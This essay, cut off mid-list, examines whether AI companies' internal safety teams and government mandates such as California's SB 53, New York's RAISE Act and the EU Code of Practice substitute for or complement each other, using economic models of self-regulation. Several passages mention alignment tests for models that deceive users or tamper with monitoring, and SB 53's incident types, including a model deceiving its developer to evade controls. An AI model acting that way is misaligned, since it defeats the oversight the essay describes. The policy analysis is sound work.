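# Internal safety teams and AI safety mandates: substitutes or complements?

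## What internal safety teams do and what the mandates are

An internal safety team consists of employees at an artificial intelligence (AI) company who assess, reduce or manage the dangers of the company's own models. Some test what a new model can do. Others do alignment research, studying whether a model behaves as its developers intend, or manage ordinary corporate risk, tracking what the company has promised and whether it has delivered. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable models, and all three employed such people before any law required this kind of safety work.

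AI safety mandates are enforceable requirements that a government imposes on these companies. They are newer than the teams. California's SB 53, the first in the United States, took effect in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois follow in 2027. Safety teams were already doing much of what these laws require, so people disagree about whether good teams make the laws redundant or the laws would be unworkable without the teams. The teams' existence may also make legislatures more or less likely to pass such laws.

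### The work behind one release

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026. The safety work on it started from the company's safety framework, which predates the model. A safety framework is a company's written policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. In such a framework, the company names a danger, sets a level of capability at which that danger becomes serious, and commits to particular protections if a model reaches that level.

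Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model has reached that point. Staff give the model tools, time and hard tasks in areas such as hacking or biology, because a half-hearted test would understate what an attacker could get out of it. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

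Alignment tests assess what a model tends to do when it has the chance, rather than what it could do if pushed. Testers check, for example, whether it deceives its users or tampers with the software that monitors it. These tests can change after a model's release. Nineteen days after the Astra release, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the model's published safety documentation about updates to some of its alignment tests, along with Astra's results on the new versions. Anyone outside the company who wanted to check its work would have to keep up with such changes.

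The test results determine the safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions. It said in *Path to Astra* that only a group of testers would get the most advanced hacking abilities at first, with wider access for defensive work to follow. It also set up automated monitors over every application in which Astra acts on its own, including during training and testing. OpenAI said before the release that the monitors read the model's written reasoning and can trigger a security response that interrupts risky activity.

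Anthropic handles the same problem by releasing one model in two forms. In September 2026 it offered Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone, with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and kept Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, for vetted users. When Anthropic launched the previous version, it conceded that its filters were stricter than ideal and sometimes stopped harmless requests. The company has to decide how many legitimate customers to annoy for a given reduction in risk. That is partly a business decision, and safety staff are not the only employees with a view on it.

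The team then writes up what it found, usually in a system card, a public document released with the model. These have grown long, and the one for Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, according to an outside review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that cover its models together. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an unofficial summary of the company's policy, says that when a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how this changes the report's analysis.

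Finally, internal safety teams advise executives. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the process.

### What the team cannot do

That last step shows the main limit of the job, which is that safety staff recommend but somebody else decides. None of the rules described below gives a safety researcher a legal right to stop a release, and companies have been reluctant to bind themselves in a comparable way. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not commit to automatically holding back models that had not passed independent safety tests, according to a Chinese-language news report by 張 (2026), *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*.

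The team is also not independent of the company. The company pays its members, often partly in shares whose value depends on the products they are assessing. It also sets the release date, which limits the time for testing, and controls what the team may publish. Outside testers reduce this problem only somewhat, since the company usually picks them. For Astra, for example, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and "select" AI safety organizations.

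Internal safety staff also have no professional duty to the public. A state-licensed American engineer who approves an unsafe bridge can lose that license, whereas a model evaluator has no such license and owes a duty mainly to the company. SB 53 changes this a little by protecting certain safety employees who report dangers, but that protection is much weaker than an obligation to report them.

Safety teams can be effective without a veto, because they can still persuade executives. OpenAI did restrict Astra, which it would presumably have liked to sell more freely. But the teams' influence depends on the executives' willingness to listen, which is hard for outsiders to observe and can change with the leadership or the state of the competition.

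### The rules as of late 2026

The earliest rules were voluntary. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would, among other things, test models before release. In May 2024, around an AI summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, counts 20 signatories in *Toward a Federal Framework*. Companies face no legal penalty for breaking either set of promises, and the governments that had encouraged them turned to other priorities. The word "safety" was dropped from the names of the next two summits in the series, in Paris and India.

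California turned several of these promises into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a tougher bill. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million.

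New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December and signed a final, amended version on March 27, 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the amendments brought it closer to the California law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the reports will be exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A new state office opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

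Illinois requires outside audits, which are optional in California and New York. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, requires large developers to write risk frameworks and undergo independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), so nobody yet knows how the audits will go.

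The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing them with fines. A company can show that it complies by signing the voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which has a chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still meet the duties. The compute threshold for the strictest duties is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and CSIS judges that the European regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law.

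The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI safety, and for most of 2025 and 2026 the federal government focused on restraining state AI regulation. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state laws (federal preemption). In April the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's xAI against a Colorado law, the only state AI law the executive order singled out (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

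The position softened somewhat after Anthropic announced a model in April 2026 that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. White House officials considered requiring a government review before release. According to CSIS, the order issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme in which companies can give the government early access to their models. That same month, however, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models. The government can therefore give an AI company a binding order, but it has not set standing safety duties for these companies that apply before a crisis.

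Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released draft federal legislation in June 2026 that includes requirements for frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these requirements with the state laws. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks had stalled by late September. Democrats then won both chambers in November, and AI safety became an issue in the contest to lead them in the Senate. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, complained in an open letter to the two contenders that the Senate was "acting too slowly". One of them, Chris Van Hollen, responded with a plan that would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies, according to Giella (2026) in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader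 battle*.

### Three separate questions

When CSIS compared nine of these frameworks, both laws and voluntary schemes, it found the same four obligations in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks, and reduce them. These are close to the duties of an internal safety team. This overlap makes the relation between teams and mandates worth studying, but it also means that people tend to confuse separate arguments about it. The relation raises at least three questions, two about safety and one about politics. The answers can point in opposite directions, since a team could make a law work much better once it exists and still make legislators less inclined to pass it.

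*Do internal teams make mandates less necessary?* Brookings observes that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claimed to do. This could mean that the law adds little, or that it matters most for a company that stops doing these things or never started. John Bailey leans toward the second view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally wary of regulation. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. Economic theory helps explain when voluntary effort can replace law, but the more direct evidence is what companies did before and after the laws took effect, and what happened in older industries that asked regulators to trust their own safety departments.

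*Can mandates be carried out without internal teams?* A law that orders a company to test its models and follow a written plan needs people who can do both. The text of each law shows how much it relies on such people, and the first year of SB 53 gives some evidence of how this works in practice. The alternative is expertise outside the companies, which is still limited. The New York office appointed its first full-time employee in September 2026, 張 reports. The state has also launched a research center at Binghamton, with $55 million in funding, that is meant to evaluate advanced models independently and help review the companies' frameworks. If the center and the Illinois auditors do their work well, the mandates will depend less on company staff, though company staff will still have to build the safeguards.

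The presence of these teams could help or hurt the political case for mandates. Legislators who see capable people working on the problem may decide that it is under control, or they may decide that a requirement is reasonable because companies can evidently meet it. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law, which is consistent with either effect. Company practice may have given lawmakers something they could pass, or it may have limited what they asked for. Distinguishing between these explanations requires other evidence: survey experiments that vary what people hear about voluntary action and then measure their support for legislation, detailed histories of particular bills, and public statements by safety staff, including those who quit.

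## What theory predicts

Economists call two things substitutes if having one lowers the value of the other or the demand for it, as with tea and coffee, and complements if having one raises that value or demand, as with printers and ink. Safety teams and mandates could be either. They are complements in producing safety if a mandate removes more harm at a company with a safety team than at one without, and substitutes if it removes less. They are complements in politics if the existence of safety teams makes legislatures more likely to pass a mandate, and substitutes if it makes them less likely to.

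### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an AI company with no safety team and no mandate causes 10 units of expected harm a year (the average across all possible outcomes). This number and the others in this table are invented.

| | No mandate | Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| No team | 10 | 9 |
| Team | 7 | 4 |

The mandate removes 3 units of harm at a company with a safety team but only 1 at a company without one, because a company with nobody qualified to test a model will do the required tests badly. The team and the mandate are therefore complements in producing safety, so the team also removes more harm under the mandate, 5 units instead of 3.

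If expected harm is instead 5 with only a team, 6 with only a mandate and 4 with both, the mandate removes 4 units of harm at a company without a team but only 1 at a company with one, so the team and the mandate are substitutes. This could happen if the mandate mostly required tests that the team was already running. The mandate would still do some good at the company with a team, but whether that justified its cost would depend on how bad a unit of harm is.

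If the existence of teams made a mandate politically less likely, cutting its chance from 50 percent to 20 percent, expected harm in the table's example would be 9.5 without teams and 6.4 with them, so the teams would still be worth having. They would be worth having even if they made a mandate impossible, since harm is lower with a team alone (7) than with a mandate alone (9).

Anyone who thinks that company safety teams do net damage by weakening the case for a mandate also has to think that the mandate would work well without them. Suppose that harm is 10 with neither a team nor a mandate, 8 with only a team, 3 with only a mandate and 2 with both. If teams cut the chance of a mandate from 60 percent to 10 percent, they raise expected harm from 5.8 to 7.4. The more modest complaint, that teams are useful but prevent a law that would have made them even more useful, doesn't require the mandate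 to work well alone.

### The case for relying on companies

The best argument for substitution in producing safety starts from the fact that the people who trained a model know how they did it and can test versions that nobody outside has seen. Even supporters of regulation grant much of this. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommended binding requirements for frontier developers while assuming that developers are best placed to innovate on safety practices and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information.

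Companies can also change safety tests faster than regulators can. OpenAI revised some of Astra's alignment tests within weeks, whereas an agency that had written the old tests into a rule might have needed a year to change it. Until then, the company's staff would have had to run tests they knew were out of date, leaving less time for better work.

A company also has selfish reasons to use what its staff know. If customers blame it for an accident, it loses business. Egorov and Harstad (2015), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, cite the 1995 boycott of Shell over its plan to sink an old oil storage facility at sea. Sales at Shell's German stations fell by as much as 40 percent, and the company dropped the plan after two months. A company that expects to be liable for damage should also be willing to spend money on preventing it. Finally, companies may compete to look safe. Once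 one publishes a safety framework, rivals without one look careless, and customers and job applicants may notice. People in the industry call this a "race to the top".

If all of these incentives are strong, a company will hire a good safety team and listen to it without any law, and a mandate will add mostly paperwork. But each incentive covers only part of the harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and prevents $200 million of expected harm, of which the company would bear $30 million in lost sales and lawsuits. The safeguard is worth it for society, but the company loses $20 million by adopting it. Liability could close the gap if courts made the company pay for all the harm. However, victims of a cyberattack would have to show that a particular model made it possible, and a catastrophe could cause more harm than the company can afford to pay for.

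Competition can also lead developers to test too little. Every developer might prefer that they all test for two more months, but none wants to wait alone while the others sell. This gives a company with a good safety team a reason to want a mandate, since the law would hold its competitors to the same delay.

A race to the top also doesn't influence companies that don't care about looking safe, and the danger may come from one of them. A careful developer's filters don't protect against an equally capable model that someone else releases without filters. A company can also stop its voluntary measures without outside approval, whether by shrinking the safety team, overruling it or rewriting the safety framework.

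These replies are good reasons to expect companies to do less than the public would want. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called industry self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough. That seems right given the incentives, but neither the replies nor that judgment establishes how large the shortfall would be.

### Volunteering just enough to prevent a law

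A standard model of substitution in the political sense comes from *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), which is about pollution. In the model, people who want a law have to organise, raise money and lobby for it, which is expensive, and firms can exploit that expense.

The model has three steps. First, firms decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then see what the firms have done and decide whether organising is worth the effort. If they organise, both sides lobby, and the result is a law. Firms make their choice by working backwards from the last step. They predict how much consumers would gain from a campaign, given the cleanup already done, and choose the smallest voluntary cleanup that would make a campaign not worth the effort.

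Suppose a law is worth 100 to the public and campaigning for it costs 30. If firms do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up with 70. If firms volunteer restraint worth 75 to the public, the law would add only 25, which is less than the campaign costs, so the public doesn't campaign and ends up with 75. The firms are better off too, as long as their restraint costs them less than the law and the fight over it would have.

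The public comes out ahead whatever the exact numbers, because to stop the campaign the firms have to volunteer at least as much as the public would have had after paying for it, which here is 70. The firms keep consumers out of politics by giving them most of what they want, whereas in the usual economic theory of deterrence, an established firm keeps a rival out of its market by making entry unprofitable.

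However, firms need to volunteer less as the cost of campaigning rises. If it rises from 30 to 60, they need to volunteer only 40, and if it rises above 100, they can volunteer nothing. Voluntary effort therefore depends on a believable threat of law. Maxwell and colleagues tested this prediction on American data and found that an increased threat of regulation, measured by membership in conservation groups, led firms to release fewer toxic chemicals. This is evidence that firms respond to the threat, but it doesn't show that their response prevented any laws.

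Under the model, an AI company's safety team is part of what the company offers the public in place of legislation, and that offer may be perfectly good. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an essay in the magazine *Regulation*, Thomas Lyon, one of the model's three authors, argued that citizens can press for a law later if voluntary action proves insufficient, because they still have the political resources they saved.

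### When the restraint is empty or temporary

The favourable result requires the public to know how much restraint firms actually deliver. Suppose firms announce restraint worth 75 but deliver only 40. If people believe the announcement, they don't campaign, and they get 40 instead of the 70 they could have had by campaigning. This is a bigger worry for AI than for toxic releases, because outsiders can measure releases at the factory fence but can rarely see whether a safety team changed a decision.

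Companies may also restrain themselves for a while and then stop. If the benefits in the example are spread evenly over ten years, the law is worth 10 a year and the voluntary effort 7.5. If the companies stop after four years, the public has received 30, and a law for the remaining six years is worth 60. If a campaign still costs 30, the public wages it and ends up with 60 in total, less than the 70 it would have had by campaigning at the start. If the companies have meanwhile become rich enough to push the cost of a campaign above 60, the public doesn't campaign and is left with 30. Lyon's point about saved resources therefore only partly answers the worry, because the public has lost the law's extra benefits in the early years and the later fight may be harder.

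Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, modelled promises of this kind directly. A polluter agrees with a regulator to cut pollution, but the agreement isn't legally binding. If the polluter breaks it, the regulator can only ask Congress for a law, and the polluter lobbies Congress to weaken that law. The polluter keeps its promise only if

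cost of keeping the promise ≤ δ × (cost of complying with the law + cost of lobbying)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 for how much the polluter cares about costs that come later. Say that keeping the promise costs 60, complying with the law would cost 50 and lobbying would cost 20. A patient firm with δ = 0.9 compares 60 with 63 and keeps its word. A firm with δ = 0.8 compares 60 with 56 and breaks it. Glachant points out that such a firm may sign with no intention of complying, simply to postpone the law.

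Lobbying has two effects in this model. If Congress is easy to lobby, the law would be weak, which makes a voluntary agreement look better by comparison. But the law is also the punishment for breaking the agreement, so a weak law gives the firm less reason to keep it. Similarly, the AI companies most able to weaken a future law should have the least to fear from breaking their promises.

### Delay

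In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, firms act first and the public then decides. In Egorov and Harstad's model, everyone can act at any time. The simplest version has one firm, which can restrain itself, and one regulator, which can impose a rule. Both prefer self-restraint to a rule, because a rule brings inspections and paperwork. But the firm would most like to do nothing, which is the regulator's least preferred outcome.

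This gives the regulator and the firm each a reason to wait. The regulator holds off if it expects the firm to act soon, because waiting saves the administrative cost, and the firm has no reason to act if it expects the regulator to hold off. But a regulator that expects nothing from the firm will step in at once, and a firm that expects this will restrain itself first. No predictable plan is therefore stable, and in equilibrium each side acts at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between acting and waiting.

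Let *c* be the firm's yearly cost of self-regulation and *k* the extra cost to it of a public rule. Let *s* be the yearly benefit that the regulator sees in self-regulation and *q* its own extra cost of running a public rule. Future costs and benefits shrink at the yearly discount rate *r*. If the regulator acts now, it gets *s* − *q* a year. If it waits for a firm that self-regulates at rate φ, waiting is worth φ*s*/(*r* + φ) a year. Setting the two equal gives the firm's rate, and the same reasoning for the firm gives the regulator's rate, γ:

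φ = *r*(*s* − *q*)/*q* and γ = *rc*/*k*

An example with invented numbers illustrates the result. If *r* = 5 percent, *c* = 10, *k* = 5, *s* = 10 and *q* = 2, the firm self-regulates at a rate of 0.2 a year and the regulator steps in at a rate of 0.1. The average wait before either acts is about 3.3 years, and the chance of a public rule is 33 percent. If the regulator's extra cost doubles to 4, the average wait grows to 5.7 years and the chance of a public rule rises to 57 percent. The higher cost makes a public rule more likely because a firm facing a more reluctant regulator waits longer to self-regulate, so the regulator more often has to act.

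The delay offsets the whole saving in administrative cost, so the regulator ends up exactly as well off as if it had imposed the rule on day one. The firm gains, but the people who benefit from the restraint lose. In the two cases above, they get 86 and 78 percent of the value of an immediate rule.

If there is no regulator and the firm faces only activists who can boycott it, however, the firm's ability to restrain itself is good for the activists, because it gives them something to win. The published version, Egorov and Harstad (2017), concludes that "private politics" (activism and corporate self-regulation) benefits activists and harms firms when there is no active regulator, and does the reverse when there is one. By this reasoning, voluntary safety work at AI companies most clearly benefits the public where no law is expected. Where a legislature is ready to act, the same work may help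 the companies delay regulation.

Egorov and Harstad argue that the threat of public regulation encourages self-regulation, but that self-regulation discourages public regulation. They decline to call the two either substitutes or complements. Both effects could appear in the history of a single AI bill.

The model assumes that self-regulation is irreversible. That is roughly true of a factory that has rebuilt its production line, but a company can quickly dissolve a safety team. Egorov and Harstad also consider a firm that cannot make a credible commitment, and in that case the regulator acts immediately because it gains nothing by waiting. The model therefore implies that governments have less reason to wait for AI companies to regulate themselves than for many polluters, unless the companies find a way to make their commitments binding.

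### Voluntary work that invites a law

Voluntary action can also make a law more likely, by showing that the required behaviour is affordable. Lyon's example is DuPont, once the world's leading producer of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 called for production to fall by half by 1999. After new evidence of damage in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop production by 1999. In June 1990 governments tightened the Protocol to require a complete phase-out by 2000, and many people credited DuPont with motivating the change.

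DuPont profited because it was ahead of its competitors in developing alternatives to CFCs. In Lyon's account, its offer worked better than lobbying might have because it was costly evidence. If one company could do without CFCs, regulators could conclude that others could too. An AI company that tests its models thoroughly and still makes money gives legislators similar evidence, even if it doesn't intend to.

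Some companies won't want to use voluntary safety work to head off regulation. Maxwell, in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, studied firms that can comply cheaply. If such a firm does a lot voluntarily, it lowers the risk of regulation, but it also reveals its low costs and becomes a target for strict enforcement if a law passes anyway. It may be better off doing only as much as the rest of the industry. A leading AI company could therefore have a reason to do less safety work than it easily could, or at least to publish less of it.

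The prediction also depends on whether firms act together or alone. An industry that moves together can persuade politicians that the problem is under control, as in the model of Maxwell and colleagues. A single firm that moves ahead of the others, as DuPont did, may want a law that imposes costs on its rivals. The largest AI companies all have safety staff, which resembles an industry moving together, but some do more than others, and those may still want a law.

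Governments can increase an industry's incentive to resist legislation by offering voluntary programmes. Lyon warned that an industry has more reason to spend money on defeating a bill if it expects a friendly voluntary scheme to follow. His example was climate policy in 1993, when the Clinton administration dropped its proposed energy tax after fierce opposition and turned to subsidies and voluntary programmes.

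### Laws that put the company's own staff to work

Another line of theory treats company staff as the means by which the law works, rather than treating the law as an alternative to what companies do for themselves. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed one version, enforced self-regulation, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), building on an earlier proposal by Braithwaite. Each company writes its own safety rules, and a government agency approves them or sends them back for improvement. The company's compliance staff then check that everyone follows the rules. Breaking an approved rule is an offence, even though the company wrote it.

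Braithwaite's proposal dealt with the weak position of internal staff more directly than most AI rules do. If management overruled the compliance group, its head would have to report this to the agency. The government could then spend less time inspecting factories and more time checking that the compliance group was independent and did its job. The scheme needs an agency that can recognise a bad set of rules, make spot checks and escalate to serious penalties, because otherwise companies would write rules that suited them.

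Management-based regulation is a related but looser idea. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, used the term for rules that require companies to plan how to achieve a public goal but let them choose the methods. They contrast it with technology-based regulation, which prescribes the equipment, and performance-based regulation, which prescribes the result. Under a management-based rule, a food processor has to work out where contamination could enter its production line and decide how to control it there. Most of the AI mandates described earlier are management-based, since they require a company to write and follow a safety framework without dictating the tests.

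Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based regulation where companies differ a lot and the government can't easily measure the result. Under those conditions, one prescribed technology will be wrong for many companies, and the government can't enforce a performance standard. AI clearly meets the second condition, because nobody can measure a catastrophe that a company may have prevented. It meets the first less well, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they do it in broadly similar ways. But the technology changes so quickly that a prescribed safeguard could soon be wrong for all of them, which also supports management-based regulation.

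Such a law delegates most of the work to companies, but the government still has to oversee them. Coglianese and Lazer expected that regulators would need to intervene at several stages of production, and found the meaning of "good management" ambiguous. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe the government as a "meta-regulator" that directs companies to regulate themselves and keeps the power to judge whether they do it adequately. If the government never uses that power, a company can satisfy the law with a well-written plan that its engineers ignore.

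If the theory is right, teams and management-based mandates are complements in producing safety, much as in the table above. The team provides the competent people needed to write the plan, and the mandate gives executives a legal reason to follow it. A rule with a fixed technical requirement, such as encrypting model weights in a specified way, would need less judgment from the team, so a good team might add little.

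Supporters of management-based strategies have made modest claims for them. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, thought the strategies deserved more attention but were unlikely to produce results significant or reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection. The measured effects in other industries are a better guide to their value than theory alone.

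### The same ideas applied to frontier AI

Two papers applied this thinking to AI before most current laws existed. One was by Anderljung and colleagues, who included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft but did not write on their employers' behalf. They gave three reasons why frontier models need special rules. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers find it hard to prevent misuse of a widely used model, and models can spread quickly to people who remove the safeguards.

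The paper proposed that governments help to set safety standards, require companies to register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly by licensing the deployment of models. The standards included testing models for dangerous abilities, letting outside experts examine them, basing deployment decisions on the assessed risk, and watching for new information after release. Apart from the outside examination, these are close to the duties of an internal safety team. The proposal therefore treats teams and mandates as complements, although the paper doesn't use the word, because it relies on teams to do the work and on government to make sure that they do it at every company.

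Schuett and colleagues asked how specific the law should be. A principle might require that frontier systems be "safe and secure", while a rule might require a company to follow a particular testing protocol. Rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but leave companies less certain about what is required and cost more to enforce. The paper recommended starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely watch how companies apply them, and urgently building up the government's expertise. Over time the law should probably become more specific.

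Schuett and colleagues are open that this advice assumes that companies know the most about safety but have incentives that don't match the public interest, and that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can judge whether a company's practices are adequate. The last assumption is the most open to doubt. A regulator that lacks the expertise to write a good test may also be unable to recognise a bad one, especially if most of its information comes from the team it is judging. To address this, the paper recommends close oversight and more capacity for regulators, so its approach depends on the government being willing to pay for both. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if the assumptions fail.

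### The limits of these models

A model can show that an effect is possible and what it depends on, but not how large the effect is for AI, or even its direction, without numbers that nobody has. These include the cost of campaigning for an AI law, the share of harm that a company would bear and the chance that it will drop its safety work. Small changes in a model's set-up can also change its conclusion. For a patient polluter facing a Congress that is easy to lobby, Glachant's 2004 paper favoured legislation over a voluntary agreement. A later version, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, found voluntary agreements better when lobbying is very effective and neither the polluter nor the regulator discounts the future heavily. It would be unwise to base AI policy on either version when the conclusion shifted this much between them.

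The political models also treat a company as a single decision-maker with one set of preferences, so they leave out the possibility that members of an internal safety team may disagree with their executives, speak in favour of a bill that the company opposes, or resign and explain why. The models also include little learning. Voluntary safety work changes both what legislators know about the risks and how worried they are, and these effects could work against each other. Experiments can isolate part of this, and those in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* measured how voluntary environmental programmes affected people's demand for law.

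The models of voluntary restraint suit harms that build up gradually, such as pollution. If restraint proves too weak, the public loses some years of benefit and then campaigns for a law. With AI, the first clear sign that a company's safety work was inadequate could be a catastrophe, and campaigning for a law afterwards would be much less useful.

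## What the texts of the rules ask of company staff

SB 53 requires an AI company to publish a plan, follow it, summarise its risk assessments and report serious incidents. The company needs people who can do this, but the law does not require it to employ a safety team. The European Code of Practice is more specific, covering testers' qualifications, how much time they should have and which executives should be responsible for the risks. Under both, people inside the company do most of the work, but a company could manage without them much more easily under SB 53.

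### The duties in SB 53

The heaviest duties fall on companies above the $500 million revenue threshold, which the law calls large frontier developers. Section 22757.12 of the law, reproduced in full on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 53*, requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

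The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. These include how it sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft before release. The company must also describe how it reviews the safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and what internal governance ensures all this happens.

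Much of this work needs people who know the model well. To set a threshold for biology, someone has to work out which tasks separate a model that only repeats textbook material from one that would help an attacker, and then build a test around those tasks. The review before extensive internal use is especially hard to assign to outsiders, because a company's engineers may be working with a new model before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

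A frontier developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report, so employees who were already writing system cards before 2026 are now also meeting a legal requirement.

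Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office. The law doesn't set the number of assessments, which depends on what the company has promised in its framework.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the OES within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

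- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Deaths and injuries are hard to hide, so outsiders would probably learn of most events that cause them. If a model deceives its developer, the only evidence may be in the company's own logs, and someone has to read them to find it. Because the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company that doesn't monitor its models may never have to report deception to the state, while a company with a good team will have more to report.

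A large developer can face a civil penalty under the law if it fails to publish or send a required document, doesn't report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty. The penalty section doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, though they must also report incidents.

The rule on false statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An internal team strengthens the rule by making this exemption harder to use. A company whose evaluators had told it that a safeguard didn't work would struggle to claim good faith if it then advertised that safeguard.

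### The duties in the European Code

The Code's chapter on safety and security, available in English on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, contains ten commitments divided into numbered measures. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies.

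Measure 1.2 sets out a cycle of risk assessment. Throughout development, the company runs light, often automated tests at trigger points it set in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute. Before release it does a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. The company must always assess four risks (Appendix 1.4): chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. To test for harmful manipulation, which has no equivalent in SB 53, the company needs testers who understand persuasion as well as testers who understand viruses and software.

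Under Measure 4.1, the company defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and leaves a safety margin for errors in its tests. Measure 4.2 allows the company to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold the model back, restrict it or recall it, as necessary. This is closer to a legal restriction on releases than anything in SB 53, but the company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable.

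Appendix 3.4 of the Code comes close to a job description for an internal safety team. Testers should combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. As evidence, the Code suggests a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published test that others use, or three years' work in the field. The company must give testers enough computing power, engineering help and staff, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It must also give them enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. A company that has signed the Code therefore can't easily shorten the testing by announcing an early release date.

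Measure 8.1 requires the company to allocate responsibility for risk across five levels:

1. the board in its supervisory role, or another suitable independent body
2. the executives
3. the operational teams
4. internal assurance providers, such as an audit department, "if available"
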